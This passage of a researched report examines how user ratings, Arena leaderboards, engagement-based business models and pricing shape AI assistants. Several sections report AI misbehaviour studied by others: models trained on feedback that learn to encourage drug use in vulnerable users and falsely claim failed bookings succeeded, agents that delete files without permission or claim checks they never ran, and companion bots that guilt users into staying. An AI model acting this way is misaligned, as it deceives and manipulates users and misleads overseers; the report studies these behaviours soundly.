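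By late 2026, there was better evidence of real gains. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone worked on speeding up the same program, which fine-tunes a model. People with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up research inside that company, but outsiders can check little of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to more than one interpretation.

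People who judge their own speed accurately can still miss the extra work that falls on colleagues. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI for coding. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A programmer who rates the agent at the end of the day has no reason to count the reviewer's time.

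### When a first impression is good enough

Users can still choose the best option when ratings are inflated, because the choice depends on how the options rank, not on their exact scores. If every assistant seems 20 points better on the first day than it turns out to be, the best one still ranks first. Ratings mislead the market when they inflate some options more than others, as with friendliness in the four-week trial. They do the most damage when they reverse the ranking, as when developers in early 2025 judged working with AI to be faster than working without it when it was actually slower.

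The wording of a rating question matters as well as its timing. In the four-week trial, people who discussed personal matters liked the AI 2.1 points more over the month than those who debated policy, but found it 4.3 points less helpful. Their emotional health was also slightly worse, which matches the direction of the helpfulness ratings but not the liking ratings. The match could be a coincidence, since helping with a marriage and arguing about taxes are different tasks. Still, developers can easily ask "was this helpful?" instead of "did you like it?"

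Users sometimes rate an AI highly when it also benefits them. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment slightly preferred the ordinary assistant, which made their answers more accurate, to the more flattering one. At the University of Houston, grades rose after the College of Pharmacy introduced AI tutors restricted to course material, and in some courses every student who responded said the tutor had improved their understanding. The study, *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem*, compares different cohorts of students, so something other than the tutors may have raised the grades. Favorable results in this field deserve some caution, because a publisher has retracted a widely cited 2025 paper that found large benefits from ChatGPT, as Computing reported in *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*.

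The Turkish students overestimated how much they had learned, but they apparently ranked the two tutors correctly. GPT Base users had learned less but didn't think so, while GPT Tutor users had learned no less but thought they had learned more. A school that chose between the tutors by asking students how well they had done would probably have chosen the better one. It is unclear whether the students would have chosen it themselves, because the researchers assigned the tutors by class. A student doing homework alone can always open an ordinary chatbot and ask for the answer.

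## Public leaderboards based on users' votes

Quick judgments by strangers also decide the best-known public ranking of AI models. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became a company called LMArena, and was renamed Arena in January 2026. A visitor to the website types a question and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes for one answer, declares a tie, or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which keeps brand and reputation from influencing it.

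### From votes to ratings

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats each language model as a player and each vote as the result of a match. Every model has a strength, u, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined:

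P(A beats B) = u_A / (u_A + u_B)

Arena reports strength on a logarithmic scale like the one for chess ratings. In terms of the ratings R, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Models with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 100 points means model A is 1.78 times as strong as model B, so it wins 1.78/2.78, or about 64%, of their decisive votes. A program looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, which lets Arena compare models that voters haven't compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C about 76% of the time.

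The ratings are purely relative, which is an advantage when voters' standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 comparing pairs of unchanged models. Voters didn't know which models they were judging, but the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers started out harsher than earlier newcomers had. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change. Preferences between two answers are therefore much steadier over time than thumbs-down ratings.

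### Why developers want a high rank

TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* credits Arena with influencing "funding, launches, and PR cycles". Investors follow the ratings too. The venture capitalist Tunguz uses them to track how closely freely downloadable models follow closed ones (*Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier*, 2026), and the Chinese financial portal 金融界 carries the weekly ranking in its stock market section (*AI大模型周榜*, 2026). Buyers who can't test dozens of models themselves can use the ranking to draw up a shortlist. It's hard to tell how many sales a higher rank brings, because a model strong enough to rank high would probably sell well anyway.

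Votes determine usage directly in Max, a router run by Arena that uses millions of past votes to choose which model answers each new question. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes. It also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, so it has reason both to please them and to protect its reputation for fairness. Investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October.

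### What voters reward besides correctness

In 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude surprisingly low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, found that style explained part of this. They added the style of the answers to the Bradley-Terry calculation. For length, the adjusted formula is:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

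The strengths here are on a natural logarithmic scale, and γ measures how much voters favor longer answers. Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes a given gap count for more between short answers. A gap of 20 tokens comes to 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

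Suppose γ is 0.6, an invented figure, and two models are equally good but one always writes twice as much as the other. The wordier model's log-odds of winning are 0.6 × 0.33, or 0.2, so it wins 55% of the votes and gains about 35 points for length alone. The adjustment removes those points. The calculation can separate length from quality because a real model sometimes writes more than its opponent and sometimes less, and its results in the two cases can be compared.

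Length mattered much more than formatting. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first on hard questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may overcorrect, because some answers are longer for a good reason, such as showing the steps of a calculation.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emoji and positive tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after noticing that newer models were more emotionally expressive. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported two other biases in votes that the site collects by interrupting ordinary chats. Voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena uses the same method to correct for both.

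These corrections change the ranking but not the voters' tastes. If the ranking discounts length, a developer can gain little rank by padding answers, but training a model on the raw votes will still teach it to write long ones.

Errors are harder to correct for, because voters often miss them. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers, and found that the judges preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or ungrammatical. In July 2026, Arena published its own, much larger check, in which AI agents with web search examined more than 2 million factual claims from about 170,000 comparisons. In the text comparisons, 87% of claims were true, and answers contained five claims on average. If errors were independent, about half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim,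 though errors probably cluster in fewer answers.

Votes and accuracy had only a weak positive correlation, and Arena called them "largely orthogonal". Most of the models that voters liked best lost points when accuracy counted toward the score. OpenAI's models mostly rose or held steady, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady. Over time, nearly every company's models had become more popular with voters, but only OpenAI's had also become steadily more accurate. We would expect this if models were selected for votes and mostly not for accuracy, although developers have many other reasons to make models that people like.

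### The Llama 4 case and private testing

In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick entered LMArena's leaderboard in second place. Users were puzzled because they found it worse than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the ranked version differed slightly from the one users could get and was "optimized for conversationality". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the released version to the site and changed its rules.

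Meta had built one model for the voters and another for the public. The behavior that won the votes brought Meta publicity but wasn't carried over to the public model. A behavior can therefore raise a model's rank without spreading.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that such testing was common. The researchers began investigating after they submitted their own model, Aya Expanse, and noticed that the site showed it to voters less often than closed models. They found that a few companies, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon, had privately tested several unreleased variants and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta had tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. As The Decoder reported, the researchers also found that the site had deactivated 205 of 243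 models without explanation, which can distort the ratings of those that remain.

Arena disputed much of this, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and that Cohere, the company behind Aya, had itself tested nine unreleased models in early 2025. It also objected that the 100-point figure depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in.

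The two figures measure different things. Suppose a developer enters 50 copies of the same model and each collects 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents. Chance alone gives their ratings a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the luckiest copy ends up about 14 points too high, which is close to Arena's estimate. For a developer to gain 100 points by picking the best of ten variants, the variants' ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, roughly ten times what chance produces. Most of a gain that large would have to come from real differences between the variants.

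New votes remove the effect of luck on the variants' scores, but real differences in how much voters like them remain. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena's operators called optimizing for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing". They would be right if voters were good judges of benefit. Because voters reward length and miss errors, private testing efficiently selects the most appealing variant, even when another would benefit users more.

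Even 11 points can matter when the leading models are close together. In late November 2026, only ten points separated third place from seventh.

Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, directly address the Llama 4 problem. A developer who gets a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Since September 2025, Arena has dealt with lucky scores by marking the score of a model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. It also keeps a public list of retired models. But developers may still test multiple variants, get the results privately, and select the most appealing one. Arena also gives them conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models.

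### Votes, tasks and work in late 2026

Votes on ordinary chat no longer distinguish the leading models very well. The Chinese technology site behind IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) published these results for the week ending November 22, some of them for different reasoning settings of the same model:

| Model | Text answers | Web pages | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd (1513) | 6th (1765) | 3rd (+18.3%) |
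| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th (1506) | 2nd (1819) | 2nd (+19.1%) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7th (1503) | 1st (1824) | 1st (+27.4%) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not in the top ten | 5th (1766) | 7th (+13.9%) |

Fable 5.2 had the same rating for text as Claude Opus 4.6, which had joined the ranking nine months earlier. On agent tasks, Fable 5.2 was far ahead of every other model. OpenAI had no model in the top ten for text but four in the top ten for web pages.

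The gaps between ratings are also wider for web pages. The first model should beat the tenth about 54% of the time in the text ranking and 61% of the time in the web page ranking. Voters can try out a web page before they choose, which may make it easier to tell the models apart.

The agent ranking, launched in June 2026, is based on how sessions go rather than on votes between two answers. When someone asks an agent to do a job, such as fixing a program or writing a report, Arena randomly assigns a model to the session and measures how much better the session goes than it would with an average model. The ranking originally combined five signals: whether the user marked the task as successful, whether praise outnumbered complaints, whether the agent carried out corrections, how quickly it recovered from failed commands, and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist. The last two depend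 on what the computer does rather than on the user's opinion.

Such measures can also reward the wrong thing. Arena's first score for following corrections counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed the formula in September. More seriously, agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, and a user who believes them may well click "approve".

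Arena's Alignment Index, introduced in October, looks for this kind of deception, along with unauthorized actions and false attribution. It covers 27 models and 90,000 sessions. Arena found that models improved from one generation to the next, but even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't run.

Developers therefore have more reason than they did in 2024 to compete on finished work, at least in coding and agent tasks. The change is much smaller for ordinary chat. Arena's accuracy-adjusted ranking gives accuracy a weight of 25%, which Arena considers enough to keep inaccurate models off the top, but visitors have to switch this ranking on. Both Chinese weekly reports led with the vote-based text ranking. Standard task benchmarks can't fully replace users' votes. *Computer Agent Arena* collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents that operate computers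 and found that these benchmarks diverged substantially from users' judgments.

Votes are becoming more useful for training. In July 2026, Arena began using a reward model trained on millions of votes to rank new models in under an hour. Its rankings correlated above 0.98 with those from live votes, and Arena suggests using it to pick the most promising models from a large pool before testing them on people. In October, Arena reported that training the image model FLUX.2-dev on 5 million votes, together with explicit quality rules, had raised it to second place in the live ranking.

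## Engagement and the business models that reward it

A high leaderboard rank brings a company attention, but its income comes from the people who then use the product. Every message costs the company money to answer because the model runs on expensive chips. Greater engagement, meaning more use of the product, is therefore profitable only when it brings in more than it costs, which depends on how the company charges.

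### What another message is worth

Suppose a user goes from 300 messages a month to 600, and each message costs the company one cent to answer. With invented prices, four common business models give these monthly profits:

| Business model | What the company collects | Profit at 300 messages | Profit at 600 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 1.5 cents per message, on average | $1.50 | $3.00 |
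| Flat subscription | $10 a month | $7.00 | $4.00 |
| Payment per token | 2 cents per message, on average | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| Companion app | $10 a month, plus add-ons and ads worth 1.5 cents per message | $11.50 | $13.00 |

The flat-rate company earns $3 less a month when this user doubles their messages. It may still come out ahead if heavy users are slower to cancel. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months and earns the company $70 at the lighter level of use. At the heavier level, a subscriber has to stay for 17.5 months to earn it as much. So the company has much more reason to make people value their subscription than to make them talk for longer.

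When businesses pay per token, the supplier earns more if the model writes more. But these businesses see the bill and can switch to a model that does the same job in fewer tokens.

Some messages earn far more advertising revenue than others. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), most ad campaigns in ChatGPT now use bidding based on clicks or outcomes such as sales. Under such a system, a user may send three hundred extra messages about a novel they are writing without earning the company anything, then earn it several dollars with a single question about mattresses.

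Companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, often combine several sources of income. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined six widely used apps. Five sold premium add-ons, and three of those also showed ads. Their makers have the most obvious reason to keep a conversation going.

### Longer conversations and returning users

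The companion app Chai has published an unusually open account of how it optimized a chatbot for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a small reward model on millions of excerpts from users' conversations to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app sent the one the model scored highest.

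This made conversations up to 70% longer. In a separate test, the researchers followed groups of new users for 30 days and compared three versions of the reward model with the same chatbot without one:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
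| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative. If 10% of users would have been active on day 30 anyway, the best version raised that to about 13%.

Chai's users could press a button to replace a reply they disliked. When the chatbot chose replies that users were unlikely to replace, conversations hardly got longer, but the increase in returning users was about twice as large as when it chose replies that kept people talking. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that a company selecting for retention would make a different chatbot from one selecting for conversation length, and probably a more satisfying one. The experiment didn't measure users' well-being, so it doesn't show whether that chatbot would also be better for them.

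### Learning whom to manipulate

Chai's method only chose among the chatbot's replies and didn't change its weights. Training the model itself on users' approval can produce much worse behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety, and rewarded it for positive feedback from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. It also learned to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed out of the user's sight.

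Few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug habit, so the researchers ran another version in which only 2% of the simulated users did. The model could see a short description of each user's character, and it learned to encourage harmful behavior in that 2% and to give everyone else sensible advice.

Training can reinforce harmful encouragement even if only a small minority of users approves of it. Suppose, hypothetically, that such encouragement raises approval by 50 points among the vulnerable 2% of users and lowers it by 30 points among the rest. A model that encourages everyone loses 0.98 × 30 − 0.02 × 50 = 28.4 points on average, and training soon eliminates the habit. A model that can tell the two groups apart and encourages only the vulnerable users gains 0.02 × 50 = 1 point on average. That gain is small, but no negative feedback offsets it.

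A product that remembers its users can exploit a minority like this without annoying the majority, because it doesn't have to behave the same way with everyone. Paid raters are harder to target, since the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer.

The usual safeguards helped only partly. Mixing in safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

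Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behavior, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward manipulation. It does show that a developer can't rule out manipulation just because few users would reward it.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Companies also use AI to win over audiences that aren't its users, such as shoppers reading an advertisement. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models compete for such audiences. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. An audience of 20 people, simulated by GPT-4o-mini, chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

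The paper's abstract pairs some gains with increases in deception that came from different training runs. In the table below, each pair of figures comes from the same run. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Messages with false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
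| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation for Qwen on social media, which is a rise from about 17 to about 49 posts out of 1,024. The increase for Llama's sales pitches is only from about 23 to 27. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another raised the number of deaths in a bombing from 78 to 80.

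Deception and success also didn't always increase together. One version of Qwen misrepresented products 57% more often after training but made almost no additional sales, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate.

The simulated shoppers couldn't look anything up, return a product or warn their friends, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize fabrications. They also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to the simulated result. This shows that the sales technique works on people, but not that they were responding to the false claims.

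The results also depend on how the researchers simulated the audience. They repeated the experiment with people defined by age, education and income instead of short biographies. The trained models still won, and misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased by 18% and 19% on average. But disinformation in the election task didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media fell slightly. Competition for approval seems to increase exaggeration fairly reliably, but it seems to increase outright falsehood only with some audiences.

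### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

Companion apps have real users and revenue, and outsiders can easily observe some of their behavior. De Freitas and colleagues found that in 12% to 23% of conversations on three services, users said goodbye to the chatbot instead of just closing the app. They did so more often in long conversations.

The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and said goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six apps. On five of them, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and is legally a public benefit corporation, never used emotional pressure.

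These figures don't show what caused the behavior. A company may have selected it because it kept people talking, or a character may be imitating the clingy lovers of popular fiction. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although it had published its work on optimizing conversation length two years earlier.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on those in the apps, and participants could then leave or continue. The researchers paid a bonus for extra time, but participants didn't know about it in advance. In a later study, 1,137 other people read one of the manipulative replies, or a plainer neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

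| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 73.8 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer. The hint kept them longest, an average of 98 seconds compared with 16 after a neutral farewell. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

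People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The hint made them curious, the more forceful replies made some of them angry enough to argue, and others were being polite. About three quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave.

People who read the needy and coercive replies were much more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. The hint did not have this effect, although people recognized it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that tracked both usage and cancellations would therefore have reason to drop the needy and coercive replies and keep the hint. ChatGPT's teasers, which OpenAI cut back in March 2026, resembled the hint.

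The evidence on cancellations is weaker than the evidence on staying. The people who rated the replies were imagining an app they had never used and saw only one exchange. Someone who gets the same teaser every night for a month might tire of it or stop noticing it.

### Advertising comes to assistants

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company promises that ads will stay separate from answers and won't influence them, and that advertisers won't see conversations. It also says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Digiday reported that the announcement's author, Fidji Simo, had led the launch of ads in Facebook's news feed.

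By the end of August, less than 200 days after launch, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so that was less than a dollar per user per year, compared with $96 from a Go subscription. OpenAI still had far more to gain from persuading a free user to subscribe than from showing them more ads. Some advertising agencies also complained that the ads didn't perform well, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

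OpenAI's rules limit what it can earn from the conversations that cause the most concern. Ads can't appear near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics, so a long conversation about loneliness shouldn't earn anything directly. It could still make later ads more valuable, because in some countries, and depending on users' settings, the ad system uses more than the current conversation to choose ads.

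The promise about time spent is also narrower than it may sound, because a company can ignore how long people stay and still try to make them come back every day. OpenAI's "Code Orange" memo of October 2025 set a target for daily users. On evidence of healthy use, OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. In August it wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience "have remained strong", but gave no figures.

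ChatGPT's ads seem to be technically separate from its answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a second language model that reads the conversation and proposes ads, while the system that writes the reply runs independently. The proposed ads then compete in an auction, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

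This separation keeps advertisers from paying for particular answers, but market selection could still favor answers that are good for advertising. Suppose OpenAI tested two versions of a model and one steered more conversations toward shopping. If the company counted ad revenue when choosing between them, that version would have an advantage, even though no ad had influenced any answer. There is no public evidence that OpenAI does this. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that optimize ads and those that shape the model's behavior, which would make this kind of selection harder.

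Google has created a more direct reward for longer conversations. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reported in October that the company now shows ads to Americans during follow-up questions in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, so each follow-up is a new chance to show an ad. A Google DeepMind job listing also points to plans for conversation-based ads in the Gemini assistant, according to *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026).

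Anthropic took the opposite position in February, promising in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude will remain free of ads. It argued that even ads clearly separated from Claude's responses would give the company a reason to maximize time spent and return visits, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it gives up less by refusing ads than a company with a billion mostly free users would. It also left open the possibility of changing this policy, promising only to be open about its reasons if it does.

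AIChief reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials about ads in AI assistants "dishonest" and accused the company of serving "rich people". Altman argued that ads pay for access, which is reasonable, since a person who can't afford a subscription may be better off with ads than with a much weaker free assistant. But his argument doesn't address Anthropic's point about what a company will optimize for once ads matter to its revenue.

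### Why engagement doesn't always win

Companies that profit from engagement have a reason to make assistants that are hard to put down, but users can easily leave, because most assistants do similar things and competitors offer free versions. De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps have sessions about as long as those of games but still lose most of their users in the long run. Chai's experiment also suggests that people come back more for replies they like than for drawn-out conversations.

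However, competition protects people only from behavior they notice. A chatbot that openly pressures users to stay will lose them to competitors, but one that prolongs conversations by always adding something more may not.

The type of customer matters too. In *The case for regulating AI companions* (2025), Goedecke argued that OpenAI had a strong financial reason to keep GPT-4o flattering, because casual users liked it. Making o3, its reasoning model for professionals, equally flattering would have been bad business, because the model would have been less useful for their work. This account of the incentives is plausible, but it only partly predicted the outcome, since OpenAI later trained GPT-5 against sycophancy and made it the default for the same casual users.

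That decision is also the best evidence that a company will risk some engagement for safety, although how much OpenAI gave up is unknown. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions for AI companies that would help settle this, including whether they have compared the effects of flattering and less flattering versions on retention and paid upgrades, and whether executives' pay depends on daily messages per user.

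AI companies can most easily afford to stop encouraging extra use when that use loses them money. When OpenAI cut back on teasers, it saved the cost of answering each message that flat-rate subscribers no longer sent. On the free plan, the same change could mean fewer chances to show ads.

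## Price and autonomy as reasons for adoption

Much of the public data on how businesses choose between AI models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers use hundreds of models through a single API. Most of its customers are app developers, many of them at startups, and they can switch models easily, so they probably react to price more than other buyers do. The data also leave out subscriptions to products such as ChatGPT.

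### Why models gain and lose customers

Few models stay popular for long. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens, and that none had existed in February. Customers often move to a newer model from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while GPT-4o lost very little. People who upgrade this way may accept the new version's behavior without comparing it with a competitor's.

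To measure the effects of price and speed, the researchers compared companies that host the same open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and run. In their preferred estimate, with other things equal, a host's daily traffic is proportional to:

price^(−1.11) × latency^(−0.13)

Doubling the price cuts traffic by about 54%, while doubling the latency (the wait before the answer begins) cuts traffic by about 9%. Some of the price effect comes from OpenRouter's own software, which takes price into account when customers let it pick the host.

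Price had less influence on the choice between models. In 2025, open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, but their share of OpenRouter's tokens peaked at 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December. Customers may have valued abilities that the tests don't measure, a familiar brand, better privacy or customer support.

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. Vercel, which routes requests from businesses' apps to AI models, reports a similar rise in *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*.

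| Open-weight models | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | 73% to 78% | Just over a quarter |

On OpenRouter, a token from a closed model costs roughly eight to ten times as much as one from an open-weight model. Open-weight models account for most of the use, but most of the money that can pay for successor models still goes to developers of closed ones.

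Low prices can't fully explain the shift, because open-weight models were already much cheaper in 2025. They also had to become good enough. According to OpenRouter, only a few companies had models that could handle demanding autonomous work in January and February, and open-weight models caught up later in the year. 许 reports in *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%* that the Chinese model GLM 5.2 came within one percentage point of Claude Opus 4.8 on a test of agents, at about a fifth of the cost. In June, the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, which its chief executive expected to save millions of dollars within months. Buyers like Lindy seem to choose on price once a cheaper model can do the job.

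How good a model has to be depends on the job. In April 2026, coding agents accounted for 20% of the tokens on Vercel and 22% of the spending, while personal assistants accounted for 40% of the tokens and only 20% of the spending, so coding customers paid about twice as much per token. Vercel's explanation is that customers spend more where mistakes do more damage, but Demirer and colleagues' data fit this poorly. In late 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for help with search engine rankings and $0.16 for legal work, even less than they paid for translation. Legal mistakes can be very expensive, but they may take years to come to light, whereas a drop in search traffic shows up much sooner.

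Habit is harder to measure. In a given month in mid-2025, slightly more than half of firms on Microsoft's cloud service Azure used a single model, and most of those that used several gave one of them over 90% of their work. These firms may be staying with a supplier out of habit, or they may have tried the alternatives and found that this one suits them best.

When prices fall, customers mostly buy more. Between early January and late November 2026, the average price of a paid token on OpenRouter fell by 84%, paid token use grew 52-fold, and spending grew 8.4-fold. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that this response weakened, with OpenRouter's measure of price elasticity falling from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. An elasticity of 1 would mean that price cuts leave total spending unchanged. Agents were also improving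 over this period, so use would probably have grown somewhat even at constant prices.

### How low prices could change behavior

A buyer who chooses by price favors whatever makes a model cheap to run. Sometimes that is better engineering, which need not affect the model's answers. But a company can also cut costs by offering a smaller model, storing the weights with less numerical precision, or having the model write less before it answers.

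Cutting back on checks of a model's work is an obvious way to save money, because companies charge the most for text that a model writes. On OpenRouter, an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached input token, which is one stored from an earlier step. The average agentic request in October contained 86,200 tokens, about 1% of them output. If all the input were cached, that output would make up about 22% of the request's cost, so a written check of the same length would add another 22%. Having a second model at the same prices follow the whole job and write its own checks would roughly double the cost.

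A buyer who considers only price would skip both checks, much as the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market stopped writing out their intermediate steps to save tokens.

Safety measures can also add to what users pay. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an automatic check that screens its actions for danger, and the company used to charge for the extra tokens it uses. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company stopped charging individual subscribers and small teams for these tokens in August, a week before making the check their default. These customers no longer save money by turning it off.

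The demand studies cover price, speed and test scores but not honesty or safety, so they provide no evidence on whether low prices have made real products less careful. Researchers could test this by giving the same safety tests to cheap and expensive hosts of one open-weight model. Lower prices might even lead to more careful work, because customers can pay for more checking. The average price that agentic customers paid on OpenRouter fell from $1.00 per million tokens in early January to $0.12 in November, so a budget that once paid for one pass over a job could now pay for eight. It is unclear how many customers spend any of the savings on checking.

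### Why buyers want agents that ask less

Agents sent 19% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. OpenRouter identifies agents by their pattern of use, such as frequent tool calls, so people may be closely supervising some of them.

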